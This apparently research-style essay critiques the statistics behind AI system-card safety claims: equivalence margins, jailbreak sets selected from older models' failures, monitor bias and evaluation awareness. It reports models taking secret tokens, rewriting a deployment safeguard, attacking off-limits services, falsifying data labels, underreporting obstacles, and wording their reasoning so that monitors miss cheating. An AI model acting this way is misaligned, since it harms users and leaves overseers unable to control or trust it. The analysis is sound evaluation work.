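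Gringras says the method is meant to distinguish "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm". For example, in one of his smaller experiments, changing a set of factual questions from multiple choice to open-ended lowered the score by one point. The drop was not statistically significant, but he did not establish equivalence either.

The verdict depends heavily on the margin. Gringras calls the ReAct effect practically negligible, though it adds one unsafe answer for about every 133 questions. A two-point margin is much too wide for rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer 0.05% of the time, a successor could do so 40 times as often and still be within the margin. Even for GPT-5.1 Thinking, a two-point decline from its predecessor's score would have meant 77% more successful attacks. For most safety tests, a developer should base the margin on how many more failures it would accept.

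Results can also be equivalent on average without being equivalent for every model or question set. The change with ReAct ranged from 2.8 points worse for one model to 2.4 points better for another. When Gringras examined the question sets separately for each scaffold, he could show equivalence in only four of the 12 comparisons.

### GPT-6.2 and "similarly"

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In its safety overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that both models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations", particularly those involving agentic work (longer tasks that a model carries out with tools). OpenAI adds that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. It also reports regressions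 in jailbreak resistance, this time without using statistical significance to play them down.

The claim of similarity comes without a number, a margin or a count of the tests that make up "most". It rests on tests for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* lists what the GPT-6.2 tests cover: whether agents get round restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive or unauthorised actions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, and follow OpenAI's principles for model behaviour. Because the tasks are fixed, OpenAI can run the old and new models on the same ones, which is a good basis for an equivalence test.

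To support "similarly", OpenAI would need to say which tests it counted, set a margin for each, and show that the confidence interval for the difference between the models falls inside that margin. If two models each misbehave on 5% of tasks, a developer would need about 2,000 independent tasks per model to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within two percentage points. For a margin of one point, which would still allow a 20% relative increase in misbehaviour, it would need about 8,100. A paired comparison could lower these figures.

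Models are even harder to compare on rare misbehaviour. If neither model attacks a system outside its task in 300 attempts, their scores are identical, but either model's true rate could be as high as 1%. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal for an agent that does millions of tasks.

An equivalence test accounts only for chance, but the two generations may also respond differently to being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, meaning it more often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenges to become harder, so he takes similar scores as a sign that safety is falling behind.

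That is plausible, but some of OpenAI's evidence points against it. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in live use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI says that what a model believes a test is for may help explain the gap. If GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra differ in how often they recognise a test, or in how they interpret it, either model could behave better in live use even if their scores are equal, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

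## A jailbreak test built from attacks on older models: GPT-6 Astra

A comparison between two models can be misleading if the developer chose the prompts because older models fail them. OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol partly on such a test.

OpenAI told several attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write prompts that would jailbreak its past models. It assembled a fixed set of attacks from these prompts, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Each score is the share of attacks a model refused when tested without the finished product's extra filters. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

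| Category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 11.5% (8.3–14.9) |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 12.1% (8.8–15.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 22.3% (18.1–26.5) |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 38.0% (33.1–43.0) |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 57.0% (51.9–62.1) |

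The widths of the intervals suggest roughly 400 attacks per category. OpenAI later added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and all ten of their scores are consistent with exactly 400 attacks. With that many attacks, chance can't explain any of Astra's gains over Sol. The smallest gap, 32.5 points on cybersecurity, is more than 11 standard errors, and the largest is more than 60.

OpenAI says the older models' low scores are "expected", because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models". It adds that the scores don't represent real traffic. Two days before the card came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the cybersecurity result, 91.5% against 59%, without this caveat. The post was about cybersecurity, and the gap it reported was the smallest of the five.

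The results for the two older models show how much the choice of attacks may matter. On high-risk biology, Sol refused about half as many attacks as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Thinking, a significant difference (p = 0.004). On severe violence, Sol did significantly better (p = 0.003). Sol may really have been weaker on one subject and stronger on the other, or the attackers may have aimed at different models in different categories. OpenAI doesn't say which models they aimed at. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called the safeguards for Sol's launch "our most robust yet". That could be true even if the model alone refused only 5.8% of these attacks, because the launch safeguards included filters that the jailbreak test leaves out.

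### How selection makes a new model look safer

Suppose 5% of prompts are hard and 95% are easy, and an old model fails the hard ones half the time and the easy ones 1% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.45%. The developer runs it once on 10,000 prompts and keeps the 345 it fails, of which 250 are hard and 95 are easy.

If the developer runs the old model again on those 345 prompts, the model will fail only about 126 of them, or 36.5%, even though it hasn't changed. Many of the prompts are in the set because the model happened to fail them the first time, and it is unlikely to fail those again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of a group chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. The old model failed every kept prompt on its first run by definition, so comparing a new model's score with that run would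 show an improvement even if the two models were identical. Running the old model again corrects this distortion.

It doesn't correct the second one. Nearly three quarters of the kept prompts are hard for the old model, compared with 5% of the original set. Suppose 5% of prompts are also hard for a new model, and it also fails 3.45% overall, but its hard prompts are unrelated to the old model's. The kept prompts are an ordinary sample for this model, and it fails about 12 of them.

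| Prompts | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| The 345 kept, first run | 100% | Not tested |
| The 345 kept, run again | 36.5% | 3.5% |

The new model looks ten times safer than the old one, although the two are equally safe. A new model that failed twice as often overall would still look five times safer if the prompts it failed on were unrelated to those the old model failed on.

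A confidence interval does not show this problem. On 345 prompts, the gap between 36.5% and 3.5% is about 12 standard errors. As with OpenAI's resampled conversations, more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

A paired test such as McNemar's doesn't help either. The developer keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, which removes every prompt that the old model passed and the new one would have failed. The new model therefore can't do worse than the old one in the run used for selection.

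The size of the distortion depends on how many weaknesses the two models share. If half of the old model's hard prompts are also hard for the new one, the new model fails about 19% of the kept prompts and looks about twice as safe. If all of them are, it fails 36.5% and there is no distortion. Successive models from one developer probably share many weaknesses, so a false tenfold improvement is close to the worst case for ordinary prompts. Attacks written to beat one particular model may transfer less well to another.

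The developer could avoid the problem by choosing prompts based on both models' failures. If it kept every prompt that either model failed in a first run, both would fail about 20% of them in a second run, and the test would correctly show no difference. For jailbreaks, this would mean having the same attackers target Astra with the same budget, then running both models on the combined set of attacks. OpenAI had some attacks on Astra it could have used, since its searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. It responded with mitigations and doesn't report how Sol would have done on the same attacks.

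### Tests made from old mistakes

OpenAI's main tests of harmful content, the Production Benchmarks, have a similar design. OpenAI built them from difficult conversations in live use, around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers. It introduced them because its older tests, like Anthropic's, had little room left to show progress. But OpenAI also says it includes scores for earlier models to show relative performance, which this kind of selection distorts.

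Whether the benchmarks favour Astra over Sol depends on which models' failures they include. OpenAI introduced the benchmarks in earlier cards, so many of the conversations may come from models older than Sol, in which case the selection would not have targeted Sol or Astra directly. If OpenAI instead adds new failures before each release, the current model will always be at a disadvantage against its replacement. OpenAI says its datasets change over time but doesn't say how.

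The results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna suggest that any such advantage is small. OpenAI found that they performed "comparably" to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on these benchmarks. If the set consisted mostly of failures by the GPT-5.6 models, their successors should have scored higher without being any safer. (They might also have been slightly less safe, which would have hidden the advantage.)

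For GPT-5.2, OpenAI had used a milder form of selection. It took StrongReject, an existing set of jailbreak test prompts, and removed the prompts on which all its models, going back to GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Removing a prompt that both models in a comparison always pass lowers both scores but doesn't change which model has more failures. The filter would favour a new model only if OpenAI applied it before testing that model, because it would then also remove any prompts that only the new model fails. GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on the filtered set. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to what looked like a real regression on illicit requests.

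OpenAI tested Astra for factual errors using conversations in which users of its prior models had flagged one. It measured how often a model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

A model can do better on the second measure without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model doesn't know a date and picks at random from five wrong ones, and a user flags one of the five. When OpenAI runs the same model again, the model still gets the date wrong every time but repeats the flagged error only a fifth of the time. The count of all errors would show no improvement, so it's useful that OpenAI reports both measures.

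That count has a selection problem too, because the test includes only conversations in which an older model got something wrong. Users flag only the errors they notice, and Astra may make different ones. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, but doesn't discuss whether the choice of conversations affects the comparison between models. The comparison would be fairer if the flags came from users of models older than Sol.

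### Evidence that Astra really is harder to jailbreak

Astra's improvement may still be real. Half the prompts in each jailbreak category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This guards against overfitting, in which a model learns to refuse one attacker's style but remains vulnerable to others.

OpenAI doesn't publish separate scores for the two halves, but the totals limit what they could be. On high-risk biology, Astra refused at least 94% of the held-out attacker's prompts, even if all its failures were on that half, and Sol refused at most about 12%. On cybersecurity, Astra refused at least 83% of the held-out attacker's prompts, but Sol could have refused anywhere from 18% to 100%. The cybersecurity totals alone therefore don't show that Astra did better on the held-out half.

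The held-out attacker doesn't remove the selection problem. OpenAI says the attacker models had instructions to jailbreak past models, so an attack can be new to Astra's training and still be tailored to Sol.

The scores of the other GPT-6 models are some evidence that the attacks still work on newer models. On high-risk biology, GPT-6 Luna refused 73.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8%. More than a quarter therefore succeeded against Luna, compared with 2.7% against Astra. If the attacks had stopped working on newer models, Luna should have resisted them about as well as Astra did. The attackers presumably didn't target any of the three GPT-6 models, so this comparison is fairer than the one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

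The card also includes tests that aren't built from attacks on older models. One measures how often a model responds safely to severe biology requests. Sol did so 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. This gain of 5.5 points is smaller than the 87.9-point gain for severe biology in the jailbreak test, but failures fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, which supports the claim that Astra is safer on biology. The evidence on cybersecurity is mixed. Astra's safe rate was lower than Sol's on requests from live chats (97.0% against 98.3%) and on one set of simulated agent tasks (99.2% against 99.8%), but higher on another set (99.7% against 98.5%). OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these tests, and differences this small could be chance.

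An outside organisation, SecureBio, tested both models with their safeguards in place, using its own set of biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and Sol refused 66.2%. Astra also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Some of the gain may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind, although correct refusals rose by 16.7 points, much more than mistaken ones did.

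### Attackers that start afresh with each model

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the model under test. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that adjust to a model's answers over several turns. It based them on internal red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to break a model's defences, and kept them out of Astra's training. These attackers look for each model's own weaknesses, so they aren't limited to exploiting the failures of older models. Some bias could remain if OpenAI developed the attackers' methods on older models, but it should be much smaller than with fixed prompts.

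OpenAI reports the results as a function of the attacker's budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. If an attempt at harmful task *i* works with probability $q_i$, and the attempts are independent, the expected score is

$$\text{resistance after } n \text{ attempts} = \text{average over tasks of } (1-q_i)^n.$$

Two models that both resist 99% of single attempts can differ greatly on this measure. If one model has a 1% chance of failing per attempt on every task, it resists all 15 attempts 86% of the time and all 100 attempts 37% of the time. If the other always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, its resistance stays at 99% however many attempts the attacker makes. A single-attempt score doesn't distinguish these models, although the first is much easier to break for an attacker who can keep trying.

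OpenAI says Astra improved on earlier models in this test. This reported improvement is better evidence for the jailbreak claim than the much larger gaps on the fixed set.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran a related comparison on indirect prompt injection. In this type of attack, somebody plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page, whereas in jailbreaking the user is the attacker. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

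OpenAI doesn't name the models on which Gray Swan collected the attacks. The attacks come from rounds held in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, and OpenAI released Sol in July, so the attackers can't have targeted the released version of Sol. They may, however, have targeted earlier OpenAI models that Sol resembles more closely than Astra does. Gray Swan also curated the attacks, and OpenAI doesn't explain how. The choice of attacks could still favour Astra, but less directly than in OpenAI's own jailbreak set.

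OpenAI gives no confidence interval for the two rates and doesn't report the number of scenarios, which matters more than the 1,810 attacks because attacks on the same scenario aren't independent. Even so, about 31 independent scenarios would make an 18.5-point gap significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A bigger uncertainty is whether Gray Swan tested the two models on equal terms. OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't say whether Sol had equivalent safeguards, so part of the improvement could come from the safeguards rather than the model.

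In OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and Sol resisted 96.23%, so attacks succeeded 18 times as often against Sol as against Astra. In Gray Swan's test, they succeeded about three times as often against Sol.

OpenAI's figures are for single queries, while Gray Swan's are for 15 attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, OpenAI's figures would correspond to about 44% for Sol and 3% for Astra over 15 attempts, which is still a 14-fold gain. The results may differ because GPT-Red supplied the attacks for OpenAI's internal test and OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red method. Gray Swan's attacks may also simply be harder for Astra to resist.

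### GPT-6.2 loses some ground

Mowshowitz reports from the card's safety overview that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He praises the company for reporting this plainly and says the adjustment partly mitigated the problem. The statement in the overview doesn't give the size of the regressions, the number of attacks or the comparison model.

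Testing with attacks chosen because they beat the predecessor makes the newer model look better, so that choice is a poor explanation for a regression. If OpenAI had updated the test with attacks that beat GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had an advantage, and the real decline would probably be larger than the measured one. If OpenAI reused the September attacks, which targeted models older than GPT-6 Astra, neither model would have had that advantage. A lower score could then mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to jailbreak in general, or only that it is weaker against those attacks.

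The adjustment makes the final scores harder to interpret. A model that refuses more high-risk requests will usually score better on a test that counts refusals, even if it is no better at recognising an attack. OpenAI had raised a similar concern about GPT-6 Luna in September, saying that some of its higher scores might reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. To find out how much resistance the adjustment restored, OpenAI would need to test the models on attacks it hadn't used to set the new boundary and count the harmless requests they now refuse.

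## A difference that passes the test: misbehaviour flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it acts more as its users and developers intend. Part of the evidence comes from a simulation of ordinary work, not from attacks on older models. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI published both counts and the number of tasks, so readers can test the difference for significance themselves.

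The simulation covers OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. It extends the resampling method from the GPT-5.5 card to an agent that edits files and runs commands. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had each model write a new final turn. One turn can include many actions, and an unreleased model taking them on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI wanted to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. The simulating model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace to work out what a tool would have returned.

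An automated monitor then gave each new turn a severity from 0 to 4. The low severities mostly cover faults such as overclaiming success. Severity 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", and severity 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. In one of Astra's severity-3 cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch of the code, so that it could deploy an unreviewed branch.

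| Severity | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
| 3 or above | 34 tasks (0.063%) | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| 4 | None | None |

Both models did the same tasks in the same test system, so the comparison avoids the bias that appeared when OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's resampled answers with its live ones.

### Testing 73 flags against 34

The text of the card gives no p-value or interval for the fall from 73 flags to 34. McNemar's test needs the number of tasks on which one model got a flag and the other didn't. OpenAI doesn't give that number, but the totals set a worst case. If the models never got a flag on the same task, the discordant tasks split 73 to 34. For counts this large, the test statistic is approximately

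$$z = \frac{73-34}{\sqrt{73+34}} = \frac{39}{\sqrt{107}} \approx 3.8,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. Any shared flags would make *z* larger. If Sol also got a flag on all 34 of the tasks where Astra did, *z* would be 6.2.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The formula for a ratio of two counts gives "53% fewer" a 95% interval of about 30% to 69%. In absolute terms, Astra had about seven fewer serious flags per 10,000 tasks, with an interval of roughly 3.5 to 11.

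OpenAI later ran the same kind of simulation for GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model in the new family. On 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. The worst-case p-value is about 0.02, and the interval runs from 6% to 57% fewer flags for GPT-6 Sol. This adds only a little support to the Astra result, because the two sets of tasks may overlap.

### If the tasks are related

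These calculations treat the 54,218 tasks as independent, but some probably form clusters, such as one employee's weekly deployments that all run into the same safeguard. The table shows how Astra's result changes if the flagged tasks come in groups that always share an outcome.

| Flagged tasks per group | p-value | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.0002 | 30% to 69% fewer |
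| 2 | 0.008 | 17% to 74% fewer |
| 3 | 0.03 | 6% to 77% fewer |
| 4 | 0.06 | 79% fewer to 5% more |

Astra's improvement would remain statistically significant if the flags came in groups of three from the same employee or project, but not in groups of four. GPT-6 Sol's would not be significant even with groups of two. OpenAI doesn't say how many employees or projects produced the flags, which would largely settle whether Astra's improvement is significant. Groups of four seem large for such rare behaviour across a whole company's tasks, but one busy project could produce them.

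The gap in lesser misbehaviour is much more secure. It amounts to about 3,200 tasks and would remain significant even if flags came in groups of 100. (Not every kind of lesser misbehaviour declined. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.)

### A monitor that may catch one model more often

A significance test on the flags can't show whether the monitor detects both models' misbehaviour equally well. If the monitor detects Sol's misbehaviour more readily than Astra's, Astra will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

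One reason to worry about this is that OpenAI says it judged misalignment from each model's chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers), but reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. Astra's reasoning also tends to be shorter and is more often empty or nearly empty.

How a model describes its actions can also affect a monitor's rating. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, OpenAI found that Astra often described its workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described getting round the constraint. A monitor that reads the milder description might miss the behaviour, or rate it 2 instead of 3. On the same tasks, the monitor sometimes raised false alarms about Sol because Sol's reasoning mentioned hacks it had tried and then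 undone. Both kinds of error would favour Astra. But this evidence comes from a separate set of tests, so it doesn't show how often the Codex monitor made either error.

For Astra and Sol to misbehave equally often, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch a serious case from Astra as one from Sol. If it caught every serious case for Sol but missed 18 of Astra's, Astra's true count would be 52, and the gap would no longer be significant in the worst case. If it missed 39, the two counts would be equal.

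An error that large seems unlikely if the monitor also saw what the models did. Deleting someone's cloud data leaves a record whatever the model writes beforehand. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions and outputs were more accurate on Astra than on Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its code, a specialised monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. OpenAI's monitor for live use reads both the reasoning and the actions. But OpenAI describes the labels in the Codex simulation as judgments of the chain of thought, and doesn't explain how much the actions counted.

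Williams and colleagues had already listed the method's dependence on a model's reasoning as a limitation. Graders often need that reasoning to tell what the model intended, and future models may skip steps in it or learn to hide their intent.

People who don't know which model wrote which turn could read the 107 flagged turns and remove false alarms. That wouldn't find the misbehaviour the monitor missed, which lies among more than 100,000 other turns. To estimate how often the monitor misses misbehaviour, a developer can test it on known examples. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this for an automated monitor of cheating, using cases that people had identified by hand, and it treats its published rates as lower bounds. To compare two models, a developer would need a separate estimate for each, because a shared estimate would hide any difference in how often the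 monitor misses each model's misbehaviour.

### Behaving better because it looks like a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding such awareness reduced it. If Astra recognises the simulation more often than Sol does, part of its advantage could disappear in real work.

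OpenAI found signs of such awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's trajectories (the records of what it wrote and did), compared with 2.8% of Sol's. The rate in the original employee traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

OpenAI replies that Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3 when it excluded every task on which either model showed signs of awareness. The exclusion removes at most 12.4% of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the remaining counts, but a 57% fall would be significant if at least roughly 20 of Sol's 73 flags remained, which is very likely.

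This answers the concern about expressed awareness well, but it can't address unexpressed awareness, and Astra's reasoning leaves more out. To explain the whole gap, awareness would have had to prevent about 53% of the serious misbehaviour that Astra would otherwise have committed. That is far above 9.6%, but the two figures needn't match, because a task with an exposed password or an easily disabled safeguard may look more like a trap than an ordinary bug fix does. Awareness could therefore be most common where misbehaviour is most tempting.

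OpenAI prefers another measure. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol each original trajectory alongside Astra's simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated trajectory 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. In an earlier experiment with GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues had raised this figure from 11.6% to 49.5% by giving the tool simulator more information, including the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses.

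A score of 42.6% suggests that the simulation was fairly realistic. It is weaker evidence about what Astra could recognise, because a different model did the judging. OpenAI also gives no such score for Sol's simulated turns, so the simulation may have been more convincing for one model than for the other. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation helps the simulator less when a new model takes a very different path from the old one. A new model that works very differently may therefore receive more invented responses, and so more evidence that it is being tested.

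### No attacks observed

In another test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string. It planted a second string on a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI developed this "honeypot" test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. With each model at its maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

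A gap that wide doesn't need a large test. Ten independent runs per model would have been enough to rule out chance. It is harder to say how often Astra would attack if OpenAI ran the test many more times. As with Sonnet 4.5's refusals, the usual margin of error would be ± 0%. A better method asks how high the true rate *p* could be before a run of *n* clean results became surprising. The probability of no attacks in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

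$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an event never occurs in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 runs and 0.3% after 1,000. Neither model had a severity-4 flag in 54,218 Codex tasks, so the limit for each is about one in 18,000, provided the monitor would have detected such behaviour.

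OpenAI's description of the honeypot test doesn't give the number of runs, but there is a clue in the results it published later in September for a slightly updated version. Sol solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3% of those runs. There must have been at least 286 of them, because one success in fewer runs would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra had that many runs, its upper limit would be about 1%. The limit would be higher if OpenAI ran each problem several times. For example, it would be about 10% if there were 29 problems, each run ten times, and every run of a given problem had the same outcome.

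A zero is also sensitive to a single grading decision. When OpenAI repeated the test with different time limits for an agent built on Astra, the grader flagged one run as an attempted attack, but a manual review found it was a false alarm. If the attack had been real, the upper limit would have risen from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Reviewing only the flagged runs can lower the count but not raise it, so a developer that reports a zero should also search for attacks that the grader missed.

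On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits. It now warns that a zero in this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and that two planted services are limited evidence about other tasks.

A test by UK AISI, which OpenAI describes in the same card, shows why the warning matters. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the challenge, such as by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

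The 12% doesn't contradict an upper limit of 1% in the honeypot test, because the rule of three applies only to further runs of the same kind. A different forbidden target or a less explicit instruction can lead to a very different rate. Awareness of testing also makes the 12% uncertain, but in the other direction. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. The institute says it doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

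### Seventeen in 10,000 against 36 in 100

Apollo Research also found a large difference between the two models. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The unequal numbers of runs don't invalidate the comparison. The 95% interval is 0.11% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol, and Sol's rate was somewhere between 120 and 360 times as high.

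If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, there would have been an 84% chance of another result with no falsified labels. Apollo also ran 20,000 controls in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare. Astra falsified nothing in these runs, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about 34 falsifications, so the explanation almost certainly changed what Astra did.

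Apollo nevertheless told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often recognised that it was in a test. At one high reasoning setting, Astra said so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra said so in 50.6%. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

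The test awareness Astra expressed in its reasoning can't by itself explain the gap in falsified labels. If Astra were as dishonest as Sol when it didn't recognise a test, and always honest when it did, it would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs. A great deal of that awareness would have to be missing from its reasoning. The improvement on this task is therefore probably real. But all 10,000 runs repeat one scenario, and Apollo used only six test environments, so the precision of the 0.17% figure is little help in predicting how Astra would behave in a different one.

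## Dozens of measures in one card: Claude Opus 5

Each of the Astra comparisons relies on a single count or rate. Most system cards contain many more differences, and the more of them a developer examines, the more will be due to chance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, and its card compares the two models on more than a hundred measures of safety and behaviour.

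The exact number depends on what counts as a measure. A simple rule is to count every trait that Anthropic scores in its automated behavioural audit, plus every score that it prints for both models in its tables on safeguards and on agents. Scores with and without a system prompt, extended thinking or extra filters count separately. The rule excludes a test of influence campaigns, which measures ability rather than safety, and any score that appears only in a chart outside the audit. The audit has 57 traits, and the tables happen to contain another 57 scores, which makes 114. (A few of the traits, such as creative skill and humour, have little to do with safety.)

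### How the audit works

In the audit, an investigator model sets up situations and tests how the model under test behaves in them. It uses each of about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand, twice, so every model goes through about 3,200 investigations. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, make up tool results, or rewind and try again, and one investigation can contain dozens of conversations. For Opus 5, Anthropic used both Mythos, a more capable model, and a version of Opus 4.8 trained only to be helpful as investigators.

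Mythos 5 then graded nearly every investigation on every trait, so it checked even a conversation about personal finances for harmful sexual content. The average scores therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparing models.

Anthropic charts the averages, each with a 95% confidence interval. The intervals account for random variation among investigations, but not for a grader that consistently favours one model's style. They may also be too narrow. Anthropic doesn't say whether it allowed for the fact that investigations come in pairs that share a scenario. If both investigations in a pair always got the same score, an interval that ignored the pairing would need to be 41% wider. Each interval also covers only one trait, so across 57 traits, about three of a model's intervals should miss the true value even if Anthropic calculated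 them all correctly.

### "Comparable" for a real decline and a possible fluke

Anthropic calls Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the audit. It says the model "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 on its tests of safeguards. The table shows some of the results outside the audit.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 97.46% (± 0.13%) | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | "High" rates maintained |
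| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.35% (± 0.04%) | 0.09% (± 0.02%) | "Among the lowest" |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 61% (± 10%) | 69% (± 9%) | "Overall comparable" |
| Refusals of malicious tasks on a computer | 81.70% | 93.75% | "More consistently" refused |
| Browser scenarios in which a hidden instruction succeeded | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | Among the "largest gains" |

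As in the Opus 4.5 card, the margins are consistent with 95% confidence intervals. For example, Opus 5 scored 91% (± 5%) on claude.ai in 120 conversations about elections. If those conversations were independent, the 95% margin would be ± 5.1 points.

On that reading, the rate of harmless answers fell by more than ten standard errors. Harmful answers rose from about 25 per 1,000 requests to about 37, an increase of 44%. Anthropic asked the questions in seven languages and, for these models, with and without extended thinking, so one prompt could appear 14 times. Even if all 14 answers always agreed and the margins of error didn't account for this, the p-value would be about 0.004.

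The eight-point rise in the suicide and self-harm test has a p-value of 0.24, so it could easily be chance. In the summary, Anthropic calls both this result and the decline in the rate of harmless answers "comparable", though the decline is almost certainly not chance. Anthropic says only in the body of the card that the rate was slightly lower, mainly because Opus 5 sometimes gave too much detail about illegal substances and disordered eating.

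In its discussion of the audit, Anthropic says Opus 5 was less warm and slightly more condescending than Opus 4.8, and more often reasoned in text that was hard to follow. It says misrepresentation of files and earlier messages also rose slightly, but within the range of noise, and it calls reckless use of tools "significantly down". It gives no p-value for either change.

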